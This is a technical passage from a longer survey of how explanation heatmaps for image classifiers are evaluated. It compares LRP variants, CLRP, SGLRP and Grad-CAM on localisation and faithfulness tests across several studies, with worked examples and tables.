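The pointing game, which comes from the work on excitation backpropagation, uses only the pixel with the highest value in a map. If that pixel lies inside the bounding box, a rectangle that annotators drew around the object, the map counts as a hit. The accuracy is the number of hits divided by the total number of hits and misses.

Gu and colleagues found the pointing game too easy on ImageNet, where pointing at the centre of every photograph gives surprisingly high accuracy. In their harder version, they keep the pixels with the highest relevance that together hold a given percentage of the map's total relevance. The map scores a hit only if all of these pixels lie inside the bounding box. Iwana and colleagues also keep the pixels with the highest relevance, but they keep a given percentage of the number of pixels with positive relevance. Both groups call their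 percentage "energy".

Suppose a map has ten positive pixels with values 50, 20, 10, 5, 5, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and only the first three lie inside the box. At 50 per cent, Gu and colleagues' rule keeps only the first pixel and gives a hit. Iwana and colleagues' rule keeps the first five, two of which lie outside the box. The two papers' results at the same percentage are therefore not comparable.

Iwana and colleagues describe counting each pixel as a separate hit or miss, which would give three hits and two misses here. But they also report near-zero accuracy for random maps. If pixels counted separately, a random map would score roughly the share of the picture that the box covers, so they may have used the all-or-nothing rule as well.

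Gu and colleagues found CLRP consistently more accurate than LRP on both AlexNet and VGG16, but on VGG16 guided backpropagation beat CLRP when only the highest values were kept. Iwana and colleagues tested VGG16 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and found SGLRP the most accurate of the three relevance methods. Guided Grad-CAM was more accurate than SGLRP below 67 per cent energy, but SGLRP was more accurate from that level upwards. Iwana and colleagues infer that SGLRP leaves fewer relevant pixels outside the box.

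Clipping may account for part of SGLRP's lead over plain LRP at high percentages, because it leaves fewer positive pixels to fit inside the box. Suppose the box covers 30 per cent of the picture, or about 15,000 pixels. If an LRP map has 40,000 positive pixels, 80 per cent of them is 32,000, too many to fit inside the box whatever their ranking. If subtraction and clipping leave SGLRP with 15,000 positive pixels, 80 per cent is 12,000, which can fit. This explanation is less convincing for the crossover with Guided Grad-CAM, whose maps also contain many zeros.

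### Masking one patch

Gu and colleagues also tested whether the highest-scoring pixel in a map matters to the network. They computed a map for the correct class, replaced the 9 × 9 patch around that pixel with the dataset's average values at those positions, and measured how far the activation of the class's output unit fell. A larger drop indicates a better map.

| Patch centred on | AlexNet | VGG16 |
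|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Peak of LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Peak of the gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Peak of CLRP1 | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Peak of CLRP2 | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Peak of guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

CLRP improves on LRP by 25 per cent or more on AlexNet, but only by about 4 to 5 per cent on VGG16. Guided backpropagation scores highest on VGG16 by a wide margin, although its maps barely depend on the class. A method can therefore do very well on this test by finding the most conspicuous part of the main object, because that object belongs to the correct class in most ImageNet pictures.

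Iwana and colleagues recognised this problem and ran the test twice, first explaining the correct class and then the class with the second-highest probability, which is often not the main object. Each time, they masked patches 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 pixels wide and measured the fall in the explained class's softmax probability. For the correct class, SGLRP caused a larger fall than LRP or CLRP at every patch size, but Guided Grad-CAM did slightly better than SGLRP from 5 pixels upwards. For the second class, SGLRP caused the largest fall at every size, and Guided Grad-CAM caused a smaller fall than CLRP. Masking the peak of plain LRP, or a random patch, raised the second class's probability.

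Covering LRP's peak for the second class with a patch raised that class's probability, so LRP must often have placed the peak on evidence for the top class instead. Removing that evidence lowers the top class's score, and softmax then shifts some of its probability to the other classes.

This is the best quantitative evidence that SGLRP responds to the class, but the test favours the method because SGLRP starts from the gradient of the softmax probability, which the test also measures. If the top two classes have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.15, SGLRP's explanation of the second class places 94 per cent of its penalty on the first. The explanation therefore avoids the pixels whose removal would make the second class more probable. A test based on the class score before softmax might favour SGLRP less. Moreover, the second class may be a similar breed of dog rather than another object in the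 picture, so the result does not show how well SGLRP separates objects.

### Removing and restoring many pixels

In *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, Qiu, Jin and Zhang examined a much larger part of each map. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a version of VGG16 with batch normalisation, which rescales the feature maps between layers.

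Their first measure keeps the half of the picture that the map ranks highest and blurs the rest. Let $y_i$ be the probability of the class for the original picture $i$ and $o_i$ the probability after blurring. Over $N$ pictures,

$$\text{Average Drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\; y_i - o_i)}{y_i}$$

Average Drop is the mean percentage fall in the network's probability for a class when the network is given only the half of each picture that the map keeps. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 counts as 25%, and a rise counts as zero. Average Increase is the percentage of pictures for which the probability rises. A good map has a low Average Drop and a high Average Increase, since the half it keeps should contain the information used to classify the picture.

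The deletion test blurs the pixels in order of relevance, 448 at a time, until the whole image is blurred after 112 steps. The score is the area under the class-probability curve, and a small area is good because it means the probability fell quickly. The insertion test starts from the blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. Qiu and colleagues subtract the deletion score from the insertion score to get an overall score.

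Another test measured the share of relevance inside the bounding box, which is the sum of the map's values inside the box divided by the sum over the whole picture. It used 500 photographs, each with a single box that covered no more than half of the picture.

| | LRP | CLRP | SGLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share inside the box (higher is better) | 0.484 | 0.595 | 0.521 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.553 | 0.567 | 0.517 |
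| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.100 | 0.192 | 0.223 |
| Insertion minus deletion (higher is better) | 0.454 | 0.376 | 0.293 |
| Average Drop (lower is better) | 25.5 | 30.6 | 40.6 |
| Average Increase (higher is better) | 25.0 | 24.2 | 21.8 |

CLRP and SGLRP both place more of their relevance inside the bounding box than LRP does, but they do worse on every measure of faithfulness, except that CLRP's insertion score is slightly better than LRP's.

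### How localisation can rise while faithfulness falls

The share inside the box depends only on where the remaining relevance lies. It does not fall when a map omits most of the object, and a map with a single bright pixel inside the box gets a perfect score. Suppose that an animal's head and body lie inside the box:

| | Head | Body | Background | Share inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP for the target | 3 | 5 | 4 | 67% |
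| Average map of the other classes | 1 | 6 | 5 | |
| Difference | 2 | −1 | −1 | |
| Difference after clipping | 2 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Localisation is now perfect, but the body, which received most of the relevance on the animal, ranks no higher than the background. Qiu and colleagues attribute their results to the same loss of important parts.

This also fits CLRP's deletion score, which is nearly twice LRP's, and its insertion score, which is almost the same as LRP's. Insertion restores the head first, and the head may be enough for the network to recognise the animal. Deletion blurs the head first but leaves the body visible for a long time, so the class can stay probable.

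Average Drop also has a rule that puts the variants at a disadvantage. If no more than half of a map's pixels are positive, Qiu and colleagues keep only the positive ones. A $z^+$ map has no negative values, so half of the picture usually stays visible to the network, but an SGLRP map with 30 per cent positive pixels leaves only 30 per cent visible. This difference may explain part of the variants' higher Average Drop. It cannot explain all of it, because insertion and deletion have no such rule and rank the methods in the same order overall.

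Blurring may also favour plain LRP because LRP emphasises edges. Blurring destroys edges but hardly changes flat surfaces, so ranking edges first removes information quickly in the deletion test and restores it quickly in the insertion test. In the related test by Kapishnikov and colleagues, an edge detector outscored Gradient × Input. Qiu and colleagues did not include an edge detector, so it is unclear how much of LRP's 0.454 comes from following edges.

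Better localisation can reduce faithfulness even without subtraction. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes a form of relevance propagation with a setting that concentrates relevance on the strongest connections. On a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, the version tuned for localisation raised the share of relevance on the object from 0.509 to 0.711. But it did worse on a removal test that replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the image's average colour. The average class score over the first fifth of the removal rose from 6.97 to 7.48, where lower is better. Concentrating relevance on the object can hide evidence that the network used from other parts of the image.

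### Why SGLRP beats CLRP in one study and loses in another

Iwana and colleagues found SGLRP better than CLRP, but Qiu and colleagues found it worse, most likely because their tests depend on different parts of the map. Patch masking depends on the position of a single peak and changes at most 81 of 50,176 pixels. Average Drop depends on which 25,088 pixels rank in the top half. An SGLRP map can peak on the feature that best separates the target class from its strongest competitor, yet rank much of the target object near the bottom.

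The treatment of negative values adds to this difference. Iwana and colleagues clip them, which has no effect on the peak. Qiu and colleagues keep them in their removal tests, so a pixel with negative relevance ranks below one with zero relevance. They say SGLRP can mark the entire object as negative, in which case deletion blurs the background first and the object last.

The choice of which class to explain may also have helped SGLRP in the first study. In their first masking test, Iwana and colleagues explained the correct class for every photograph, but VGG16 ranked that class first for only 69.63 per cent of them. For the rest, VGG16 gave the highest probability to a wrong class, which SGLRP penalises most, whereas CLRP treats all wrong classes alike.

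Batch normalisation is a weaker explanation, because CLRP and SGLRP use the same propagation kernel on any given network. Changing the network therefore affects their ranking only by changing the class probabilities or the differences between the class maps.

None of this explains the localisation results. SGLRP beat CLRP in the pointing game of Iwana and colleagues, but in the test by Qiu and colleagues its share inside the box was smaller, at 0.521 against 0.595. Negative values probably didn't cause this, since Qiu and colleagues mention them only for their pictures and removal tests. One group set its threshold by counting pixels and the other added up relevance. They also used different photographs, since Qiu and colleagues left out those where the object's box fills more than half the picture. Running both measures on the same maps would show which of these differences matters.

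### What boxes and missing comparisons leave open

Bounding-box tests cannot detect edge emphasis or blurred outlines. An oval object fills only 79 per cent of its box, and the corners are background, so a Grad-CAM patch can spill over the outline into the corners without lowering its score. An LRP map that highlights the outline and leaves the interior dark scores the same as one that spreads relevance evenly over the object, because in both cases the relevance lies inside the box.

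Localisation tests also assume that the network looks only at the object. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) object in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* that classifiers also use the surroundings, and can fail to recognise a cow on a beach. If the network used the grass under a cow, a map that marks the grass scores worse than one that leaves it out.

Neither study that scored SGLRP compared it with plain Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM is usually applied. Iwana and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM, and Qiu and colleagues scored Grad-CAM only at the second, third and fourth pooling layers. At the fourth, the share of its heatmap inside the bounding box was 0.324, its insertion minus deletion score was 0.285 and its Average Drop was 44.5, all worse than SGLRP's, some only slightly. But Grad-CAM works best at the last convolutional layer,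 so these scores do not show that SGLRP beats Grad-CAM as normally used.

The closest available result concerns contrastive excitation backpropagation, a relative of CLRP2, which Selvaraju and colleagues compared with Grad-CAM. They used a modified pointing game on the five most probable classes of each picture, in which a method could reject a class if the highest value in the map for that class fell below a threshold. Grad-CAM scored 70.58 per cent and the contrastive method 60.30 per cent. Because methods could reject classes, these scores also depend on how well a map's highest value indicates that an object is absent.

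### Exact masks in artificial scenes

An exact mask marks every pixel that belongs to the object, so relevance outside the object's outline lowers a map's score. The score still doesn't distinguish a map that highlights the outline from one that highlights the interior evenly, if both highlights lie inside the mask. Scoring this way may even penalise correct evidence. In the earlier row of eight pixels, the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule put equal relevance on two pixels to the left of the edge and two to the right. If the object is the bright half, only 50 per cent of that relevance lies on the object, although the filter needed both sides to detect the edge.

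Arras and colleagues obtained exact masks from computer-generated scenes. Each scene shows 3 to 10 simple solids on a plain grey surface, and a network answers questions about them, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The background contains no useful information. Simple questions concern only one object, and the scene generator produces that object's mask.

They defined mass accuracy as the share of relevance inside the mask, and rank accuracy as the fraction of the map's $K$ highest pixels that lie inside the mask, where $K$ is the number of pixels in the mask. The table gives the averages for simple questions that the network answered correctly. Large objects cover more than 1,000 of the 16,384 pixels.

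| | Mass, all | Mass, large objects | Rank, all | Rank, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.55 |

LRP did best with the $z^+$ rule in all hidden layers and the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule at the pixels, the same rules that CLRP and SGLRP use on VGG16. It scored far higher than Grad-CAM, but part of the gap comes from the procedure. Arras and colleagues chose the best way of combining the three colour values for each method, and for mass accuracy this meant adding their squares. Squaring gives the largest values a greater share of the total. If pixels on the object have the value 3 and equally many background pixels have the value 1, the object's share is 75 per cent before squaring and 90 per cent after. Grad-CAM has no colour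 values to combine, so its maps did not benefit from squaring. Rank accuracy is fairer because squaring a single map does not change the order of its pixels. On this measure, LRP scores 0.73 for large objects and Grad-CAM scores 0.55.

Grad-CAM's coarseness shows on small objects, but it does not fully explain the method's poor localisation. Across all simple questions, Grad-CAM's median rank accuracy was only 0.01, so in half the cases almost none of its highest-scoring pixels lay on the object. A blurred patch centred on the right object would score much higher. The network's design may explain this. Its convolutional layers process the picture without the question, so the feature maps are the same for every question about that picture. The question can change only the single weight that Grad-CAM gives each map, which makes it hard to pick out one of two objects that activate the same maps.

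The result for LRP seems to contradict the finding that $z^+$ maps ignore the class. About 96 per cent of LRP's relevance fell on objects and 85 per cent on the right one, so the maps depended on the question. Arras and colleagues conclude that the convergence described by Sixt and colleagues did not spoil the maps in their 12-layer network, though it might matter more in much deeper ones.

However, changing the class changes only the starting signal, whereas changing the question also changes the activations in the layers above the convolutional part, and with them the propagation kernel. Arras and colleagues point out that an ordinary classifier processes a picture in the same way for all classes until the output layer, so they are not surprised that the maps for different classes are similar. Their experiment shows that $z^+$ maps can highlight the right object when the network's internal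 state singles it out, but not that they can separate two classes for the same internal state, which is the problem that CLRP and SGLRP address.

### Exact masks on photographs

*Playing the Network Backward* compares LRP with plain Grad-CAM at the last convolutional block on 565 ImageNet photographs with exact masks. The LRP maps come from the $\epsilon$ rule, the stabilised form of the original proportional rule. The tests use the absolute values of all maps, so negative relevance on the object counts the same as positive relevance.

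| | VGG16, LRP | VGG16, Grad-CAM | ResNet-50, LRP | ResNet-50, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share inside the mask (higher is better) | 0.613 | 0.557 | 0.603 | 0.664 |
| Top 1,000 pixels inside the mask (higher is better) | 0.745 | 0.821 | 0.714 | 0.850 |
| Class score while removing single pixels (lower is better) | 8.61 | 12.47 | 5.14 | 6.15 |
| Class score while removing patches (lower is better) | 5.69 | 5.64 | 4.32 | 4.34 |

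LRP scores higher than Grad-CAM on the share inside the mask on VGG16, but lower on ResNet-50. When only the highest 1,000 pixels are counted, Grad-CAM scores higher on both networks. A thousand pixels cover about four Grad-CAM cells on VGG16 and one on ResNet-50, so for Grad-CAM this measure mostly tests whether the centre of the patch lies on the object. LRP may score lower because its highest pixels lie along outlines, where some fall just outside the mask.

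The two removal tests differ in scale. The first replaces individual pixels with the average colour, in order of relevance, and covers the first fifth of the removal. On this test, LRP does much better than Grad-CAM. The second removes squares of 39 × 39 pixels in order of their total relevance. At that scale, the map's fine detail no longer affects the result, and LRP ranks regions about as well as Grad-CAM on both networks.

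LRP's lead when single pixels are removed may mean that its fine detail is faithful. But removing them also scatters grey dots along edges, a pattern absent from the network's training images. Arras and colleagues raise this objection to pixel removal in general, because the network's response to such unnatural pictures may be unreliable. Removing squares disturbs the fine texture less, but it also produces unnatural pictures.

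The choice of rule affects these comparisons. A variant that gives extra weight to positive contributions beat Grad-CAM even with squares, at 5.01 on VGG16 and 3.94 on ResNet-50. The comparison does not include CLRP, SGLRP or the pure $z^+$ rule they rely on.

### Grids of photographs

Joining several photographs also avoids the need for drawn outlines. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) arranged four photographs of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid, using only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99 per cent confidence. The score is the share of positive relevance that falls in the photograph of the class being explained, so an even spread scores 0.25.

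LRP was tested with the $\epsilon$ rule in the fully connected layers, the $z^+$ rule in the convolutional layers and the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule at the pixels. On seven networks, including VGG19 and ResNet-152, this form of LRP scored highly at every depth, from the last convolutional layer to the pixels. Grad-CAM scored well only near the last layer.

Rao and colleagues trace LRP's good localisation to the last convolutional layer, which limits what its success shows. The $\epsilon$ rule produces both positive and negative relevance in that layer, and the result there is already well localised. The $z^+$ rule largely preserves these signs in the layers below, and the score counts only positive values, so the pixel map keeps this localisation. This agrees with the approximation of a map as fixed patterns whose strength depends on the class. LRP adds sharp lines to the class information, but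 it gets that information from the same layer as Grad-CAM.

The grid test also changes the network in a way that helps LRP. Rao and colleagues apply the classification layers separately at each position and then pool the results, whereas the fully connected layers in an ordinary VGG16 mix relevance across the whole picture. A good score on the grid therefore does not show that LRP would separate two animals in one photograph on an unmodified VGG16.

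In a stricter version of the test, each photograph has its own classification layers, which receive nothing from the other three photographs, so any relevance on those three is certainly wrong. Rao and colleagues put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners and explained the output for one of them. Grad-CAM at the last layer marked both, because it gives each feature map a single weight. LRP marked almost only the photograph whose output was being explained.

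LRP is not guaranteed to highlight the pixels that influence the output. Two networks with different weights can compute the same function, and the $z^+$ rule may give them different maps. Rao and colleagues show that one can rewrite a network so that pixels with no influence on the output receive high relevance.

None of the grid scores depends on where relevance lies within a photograph, so a map that only traced the edges in the right photograph would score a perfect 1. Rao and colleagues also blurred pixel maps from integrated gradients, which had localised poorly. On VGG19, localisation improved as the blur widened. With a window of 257 pixels and a standard deviation of about 64, the blurred maps beat Grad-CAM at the last layer. The pixel maps therefore contained information about the class, but it became clear only after averaging over a wide area. It remains unclear how far finer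 detail is also specific to the class, because each photograph in the grid is 224 pixels wide and the test cannot detect differences within it.

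## Experiments with other propagation rules and residual terms

CLRP and SGLRP change only the relevance at the output, so relevance still spreads within a region as it does in plain LRP. Altering that spread requires changing the propagation kernel, which researchers have done both by choosing other rules and by recovering relevance that the usual rules lose on the way to the pixels. Some of the new rules make maps depend much more on the class. Their effect on edge emphasis is harder to establish, because researchers measured localisation, faithfulness or concentration and judged outlines only by eye, if at all.

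### Other ways to divide a unit's relevance

Write $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ for the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$, and $z_j$ for the sum of all contributions to $j$. The $\epsilon$ rule is the original proportional rule with a small constant added to the size of the denominator:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

The constant $\epsilon$ matters when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives contributions of 3 and −2.9, the original rule multiplies its relevance by 30 for one input and by −29 for the other. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the factors are 15 and −14.5. These sum to 0.5, so half of the unit's relevance is absorbed by the stabiliser instead of being passed to the inputs.

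The $\gamma$ rule gives extra weight to positive connections. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, write it as

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w^+_{ij})}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,(w_{i'j} + \gamma w^+_{i'j})}\, R_j$$

At $\gamma = 0$ this is the original rule, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the $z^+$ rule. The $\alpha\beta$ rule divides relevance among the positive contributions and among the negative ones separately, then combines the two results:

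$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha\, \frac{z^+_{ij}}{z^+_j} + \beta\, \frac{z^-_{ij}}{z^-_j} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives the $z^+$ rule. The usual alternative is $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$. The flat rule gives every input the same share of relevance, regardless of its contribution.

Unit Q in the small network from the first section shows how much these rules differ. It receives −1 from pixel A and 4 from pixel B, and has 3 points of relevance to pass on.

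| Rule | Pixel A | Pixel B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original proportional rule | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| $\epsilon$ rule, $\epsilon = 1$ | −0.75 | 3 | 2.25 |
| $\gamma$ rule, $\gamma = 1$ | −0.43 | 3.43 | 3 |
| $\alpha\beta$ rule, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ | −3 | 6 | 3 |
| $z^+$ rule | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Flat rule | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

In practice $\epsilon$ is far smaller than 1, so the $\epsilon$ rule stays close to the original one.

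### The flat rule on an edge

The flat rule is the most direct attack on edge emphasis. An edge filter with weights (−1, 0, +1) sends all its relevance to the third pixel under the $z^+$ rule, but the flat rule divides it as (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). In the earlier row of eight pixels, with an edge between pixels 4 and 5, two such units fire and hold one point each:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
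|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, $z^+$ rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Relevance, flat rule | 0 | 0 | ⅓ | ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅓ | 0 | 0 |

The line is now softer and twice as wide, but it is still centred on the edge, and pixels 7 and 8 inside the bright area still receive no relevance. Blurring the last step cannot bring relevance to the interior because the first-layer units there were inactive and had none to pass down. Those units receive relevance only if the layer above also uses the flat rule.

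Kohlbrenner and colleagues show how the maps change as the flat rule is applied to more layers of VGG16. They explained the classes "Bernese mountain dog" and "tiger cat" for one photograph of both animals, using three versions of a composite. The first version omits the flat rule, and its maps highlight local features such as the cat's fur pattern. The second applies the rule to the three lowest convolutional layers. A unit in the third of these layers depends on a window 10 pixels wide, so its relevance spreads over at most 10 pixels. The third version applies the rule to all the convolutional and pooling layers, which produces the coarse blob described in the first section.

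The earlier approximation of a map as fixed pixel patterns, one beneath each position of the last convolutional layer, explains this sequence. Under the $z^+$ rule, the patterns contain the edges of the photograph. If every lower layer uses the flat rule, the patterns are the same smooth patches for every photograph, because that rule divides relevance without using activations or weights. The map then loses its edge emphasis and fine detail, so it no longer looks more detailed than it is, although its effective resolution is no higher than before.

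### Composites: a different rule for each part of the network

A composite assigns different rules to different layers. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested a combination that practitioners had settled on by looking at maps:

- The fully connected layers use the $\epsilon$ rule or the original rule.
- The convolutional layers use the $\alpha\beta$ rule, with $\alpha$ set to 1 or 2.
- The layer at the pixels may use the flat rule or the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule.

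Combining the original rule with the $\alpha\beta$ rule avoids the faults of using either one throughout. The original rule alone gives a noisy map in deep networks, because gradients there vary almost at random from pixel to pixel. The $\alpha\beta$ rule alone gives a clean map that hardly depends on the class. Using the original rule only near the output keeps its positive and negative relevance for different classes, and using the $\alpha\beta$ rule in the lower layers limits the noise.

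They measured the share of positive relevance inside the object's bounding box, using VGG16 on ImageNet and CaffeNet on Pascal VOC. CaffeNet is a shallower network closely related to AlexNet, and Pascal VOC photographs often contain several kinds of object. The test assumes that a network relies mainly on the object. To check this, they first covered either the object or its surroundings with average colours, and the class score fell more when they covered the object. In the table, "small" boxes fill at most a quarter of the picture.

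| | Pascal VOC, small | Pascal VOC, all | ImageNet, small | ImageNet, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, $\alpha = 2$, flat at the pixels | 0.307 | 0.532 | 0.397 | 0.714 |
| Composite, $\alpha = 1$, flat at the pixels | 0.301 | 0.535 | 0.347 | 0.690 |
| Composite, $\alpha = 1$, no flat rule | 0.306 | 0.539 | 0.347 | 0.690 |
| $\alpha = 1$ throughout | 0.163 | 0.403 | 0.306 | 0.699 |
| Original rule throughout | 0.236 | 0.480 | 0.236 | 0.632 |
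| Guided backpropagation | 0.212 | 0.470 | 0.312 | 0.710 |
| Even spread over the picture | 0.100 | 0.322 | 0.128 | 0.547 |

On Pascal VOC, the composites put nearly twice as much relevance on small objects as $\alpha = 1$ throughout does. On ImageNet the gain is small, and over all boxes the composite with $\alpha = 1$ does slightly worse than $\alpha = 1$ throughout. This is consistent with the composites improving class dependence, since $\alpha = 1$ throughout puts relevance on every object in view, which matters little if the picture contains only one.

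Adding the flat rule at the pixels to the composite with $\alpha = 1$ barely changed the scores on ImageNet, although it softens every line in the map. In VGG16 the rule moves relevance within a window of 3 × 3 pixels, and hardly any relevance crosses the border of a bounding box as a result. The scores therefore don't measure edge emphasis. Kohlbrenner and colleagues judged by eye how the maps looked, including how they depended on the class.

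Pahde and colleagues measured class dependence by comparing the map for the original class with the map for a random other class, on a scale where 1 means that the class made no difference. They also dealt with batch normalisation, which LRP handles badly. After training, this operation is a fixed linear rescaling, so one can merge it into a neighbouring layer without changing the network's outputs. The scores below come from networks with merged layers. DenseNet-121 is a network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers in its block.

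| | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z^+$ rule throughout | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Composite, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Composite, $\alpha = 2$ | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.44 |

The first two rows isolate the effect of the fully connected layers. According to the rules Pahde and colleagues list, this composite uses the $z^+$ rule in every convolutional layer and the $\epsilon$ rule in the fully connected layers, so the fall in similarity from 1.00 to 0.54 on VGG-16 must come from the top three layers. Noise could also lower the similarity, but the share of relevance inside the object's outline on Pascal VOC rose from 0.34 to 0.40, so at least part of the change was useful. On ImageNet, the share inside the box barely changed, from 0.70 to 0.71.

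Negative shares alone do not make the maps class-specific. Gibaru and Nyiri used $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$ throughout VGG16, and the rank correlation between the maps of the two most probable classes was still 1.00, compared with 0.76 for the original rule. Class-specific maps seem to depend on using a rule close to the original one in the fully connected layers, where the $z^+$ rule averages away most of the difference between classes.

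The composite with $\alpha = 1$ leaves the convolutional part of the kernel unchanged. It changes the amount and sign of the relevance that each position in the last convolutional layer receives, but this relevance still reaches the pixels through the same edge filters. Its maps should therefore distinguish two animals better than plain $z^+$ maps do, while showing each animal with the same outlines. Neither study measured how closely the maps follow edges.

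### Searching for the best settings

A computer can search for better values of a composite's many parameters if it has a score to optimise. Pahde and colleagues divided the layers of VGG-13, a shallower version of VGG16, into four groups: low, middle and high convolutional layers, and fully connected layers. For each group they tried $\gamma$ at 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 10. They did this with and without merged batch normalisation, for a total of $2 \times 6^4 = 2{,}592$ settings.

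The value of $\gamma$ in the fully connected layers had most of the influence on class dependence, which agrees with the comparison of composites. In the low layers, high values of $\gamma$ did well on faithfulness, localisation and concentration, and gave less noisy maps. But a high $\gamma$ makes the rule resemble the $z^+$ rule and send relevance to the bright side of an edge. The search therefore favoured this behaviour in the layers nearest the pixels, and included no penalty for it.

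One of the scores may even reward outlines. Pahde and colleagues measured how concentrated the relevance is with the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have equal values and approaches 1 if a few pixels hold all the relevance. When $k$ of $n$ pixels share the relevance equally, the index is $1 - k/n$. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, a map that evenly fills a square object 100 pixels wide uses 10,000 pixels and scores 0.80. A map that draws only a border two pixels thick around the inside edge of the square uses 784 pixels and scores 0.98, regardless of what the network responded to.

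*EVO-LRP* comes close to testing this. It tunes $\alpha$ separately for each layer of VGG16 with an evolutionary algorithm, which generates candidate settings, keeps the better ones and samples new candidates near them. The search ran for up to 300 generations of 100 candidates each, scored on 64 photographs. It had three separate goals: faithfulness, stability under small changes to the picture, and sparseness (concentration).

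Maps tuned for faithfulness or stability covered broad regions. Maps tuned for sparseness resembled the output of an edge detector, with positive and negative values along the borders of objects and sometimes nothing in the interior. The network and its weights were the same for all three goals, so the difference came from the values of $\alpha$. The outlines are therefore poor evidence for the suggestion in *EVO-LRP* that the network may recognise objects by their contours.

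This is the clearest demonstration that the rule controls edge emphasis, but it rests on visual inspection. The accompanying scores are hard to interpret. Faithfulness is supposed to be the absolute value of a correlation, which cannot exceed 1, yet the tuned $\alpha\beta$ rule scored 1.46, against 0.36 for Grad-CAM. A search that optimized faithfulness and sparseness together reached 1.44 and 0.672, almost exactly the best results of the separate searches. There was therefore little trade-off between the two scores, even though the maps from the separate searches looked very different.

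### Dividing by the net input

A more substantial change to the rule appears in Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Like the $z^+$ rule, it follows positive contributions only, but it divides them by the size of the unit's net input instead of by the positive total:

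$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(x_i w_{ij})^+}{\left|\sum_k x_k w_{kj}\right| + \epsilon}\, R_j$$

Vukadin and colleagues give an example with two inputs and two hidden units. Both hidden units have the value 1 and the same relevance. The first unit gets 2 from input one and −1 from input two, and the second gets −5 and 6. Under the $z^+$ rule, each unit passes all its relevance to its one positive input, so both inputs get the same relevance. Vukadin and colleagues object that the contributions to the second unit are much larger. Their rule multiplies the first unit's relevance by 2 and the second's by 6, so after rescaling, input one gets 25 per cent and input two gets 75 per cent.

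With this formula, a bright pixel can receive as much relevance at a faint edge as at a strong one, which they do not discuss. For an active unit, the denominator is the unit's activation, apart from the bias and the small constant. That activation is also a factor in the relevance the unit received from above, so the two cancel. For example, the edge filter has an activation of 1 on a strong edge with pixels (0, 0, 1) and 0.2 on a faint edge with pixels (0.8, 0.8, 1). If both units feed the same unit above through equal weights, the $z^+$ rule gives the bright pixel five times as much relevance at the strong edge, while the new rule gives it the same amount at both edges.

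Strong edges therefore lose one of their advantages over faint ones but keep the one that max-pooling gives them. Flat areas gain nothing, since inactive units receive no relevance under this rule either. In theory, the rule should make faint textures more visible without filling in uniform surfaces. Vukadin and colleagues, again judging by eye, describe their maps as sparse and free of noise. They do not measure edge emphasis.

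Their scores also reflect a second change, in the starting signal. The output unit for the target class starts with $1$ and each of the others with $-1/N$, where $N$ is the number of classes. CLRP starts with nearly the same signal, so it is the fair comparison. In one test, they explain one photograph in a grid of four, as Rao and colleagues did. A map with a share $p$ of its positive relevance in that photograph scores about $2p - 1$, or zero if this is negative. In the removal test, they replace the highest-ranked pixels with a blend of their neighbours and measure how much of the output remains.

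| VGG16, ImageNet | Grid test (higher is better) | Removal test (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| New rule with contrastive start | 0.676 | 0.184 |
| CLRP | 0.407 | 0.229 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.665 | 0.177 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.424 | 0.207 |
| $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ throughout | 0.016 | 0.226 |
| $z^+$ rule throughout | 0.003 | 0.199 |

The new rule clearly beats CLRP on VGG16, so the kernel matters even when the starting signal is almost the same. It does no better than CLRP on ResNet-50, where the grid scores are 0.750 and 0.792. Like the blurring tests, the removal test may favour maps that rank edges first. The $z^+$ rule does well on the removal test even though it barely depends on the class.

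### The remainder of the Taylor expansion

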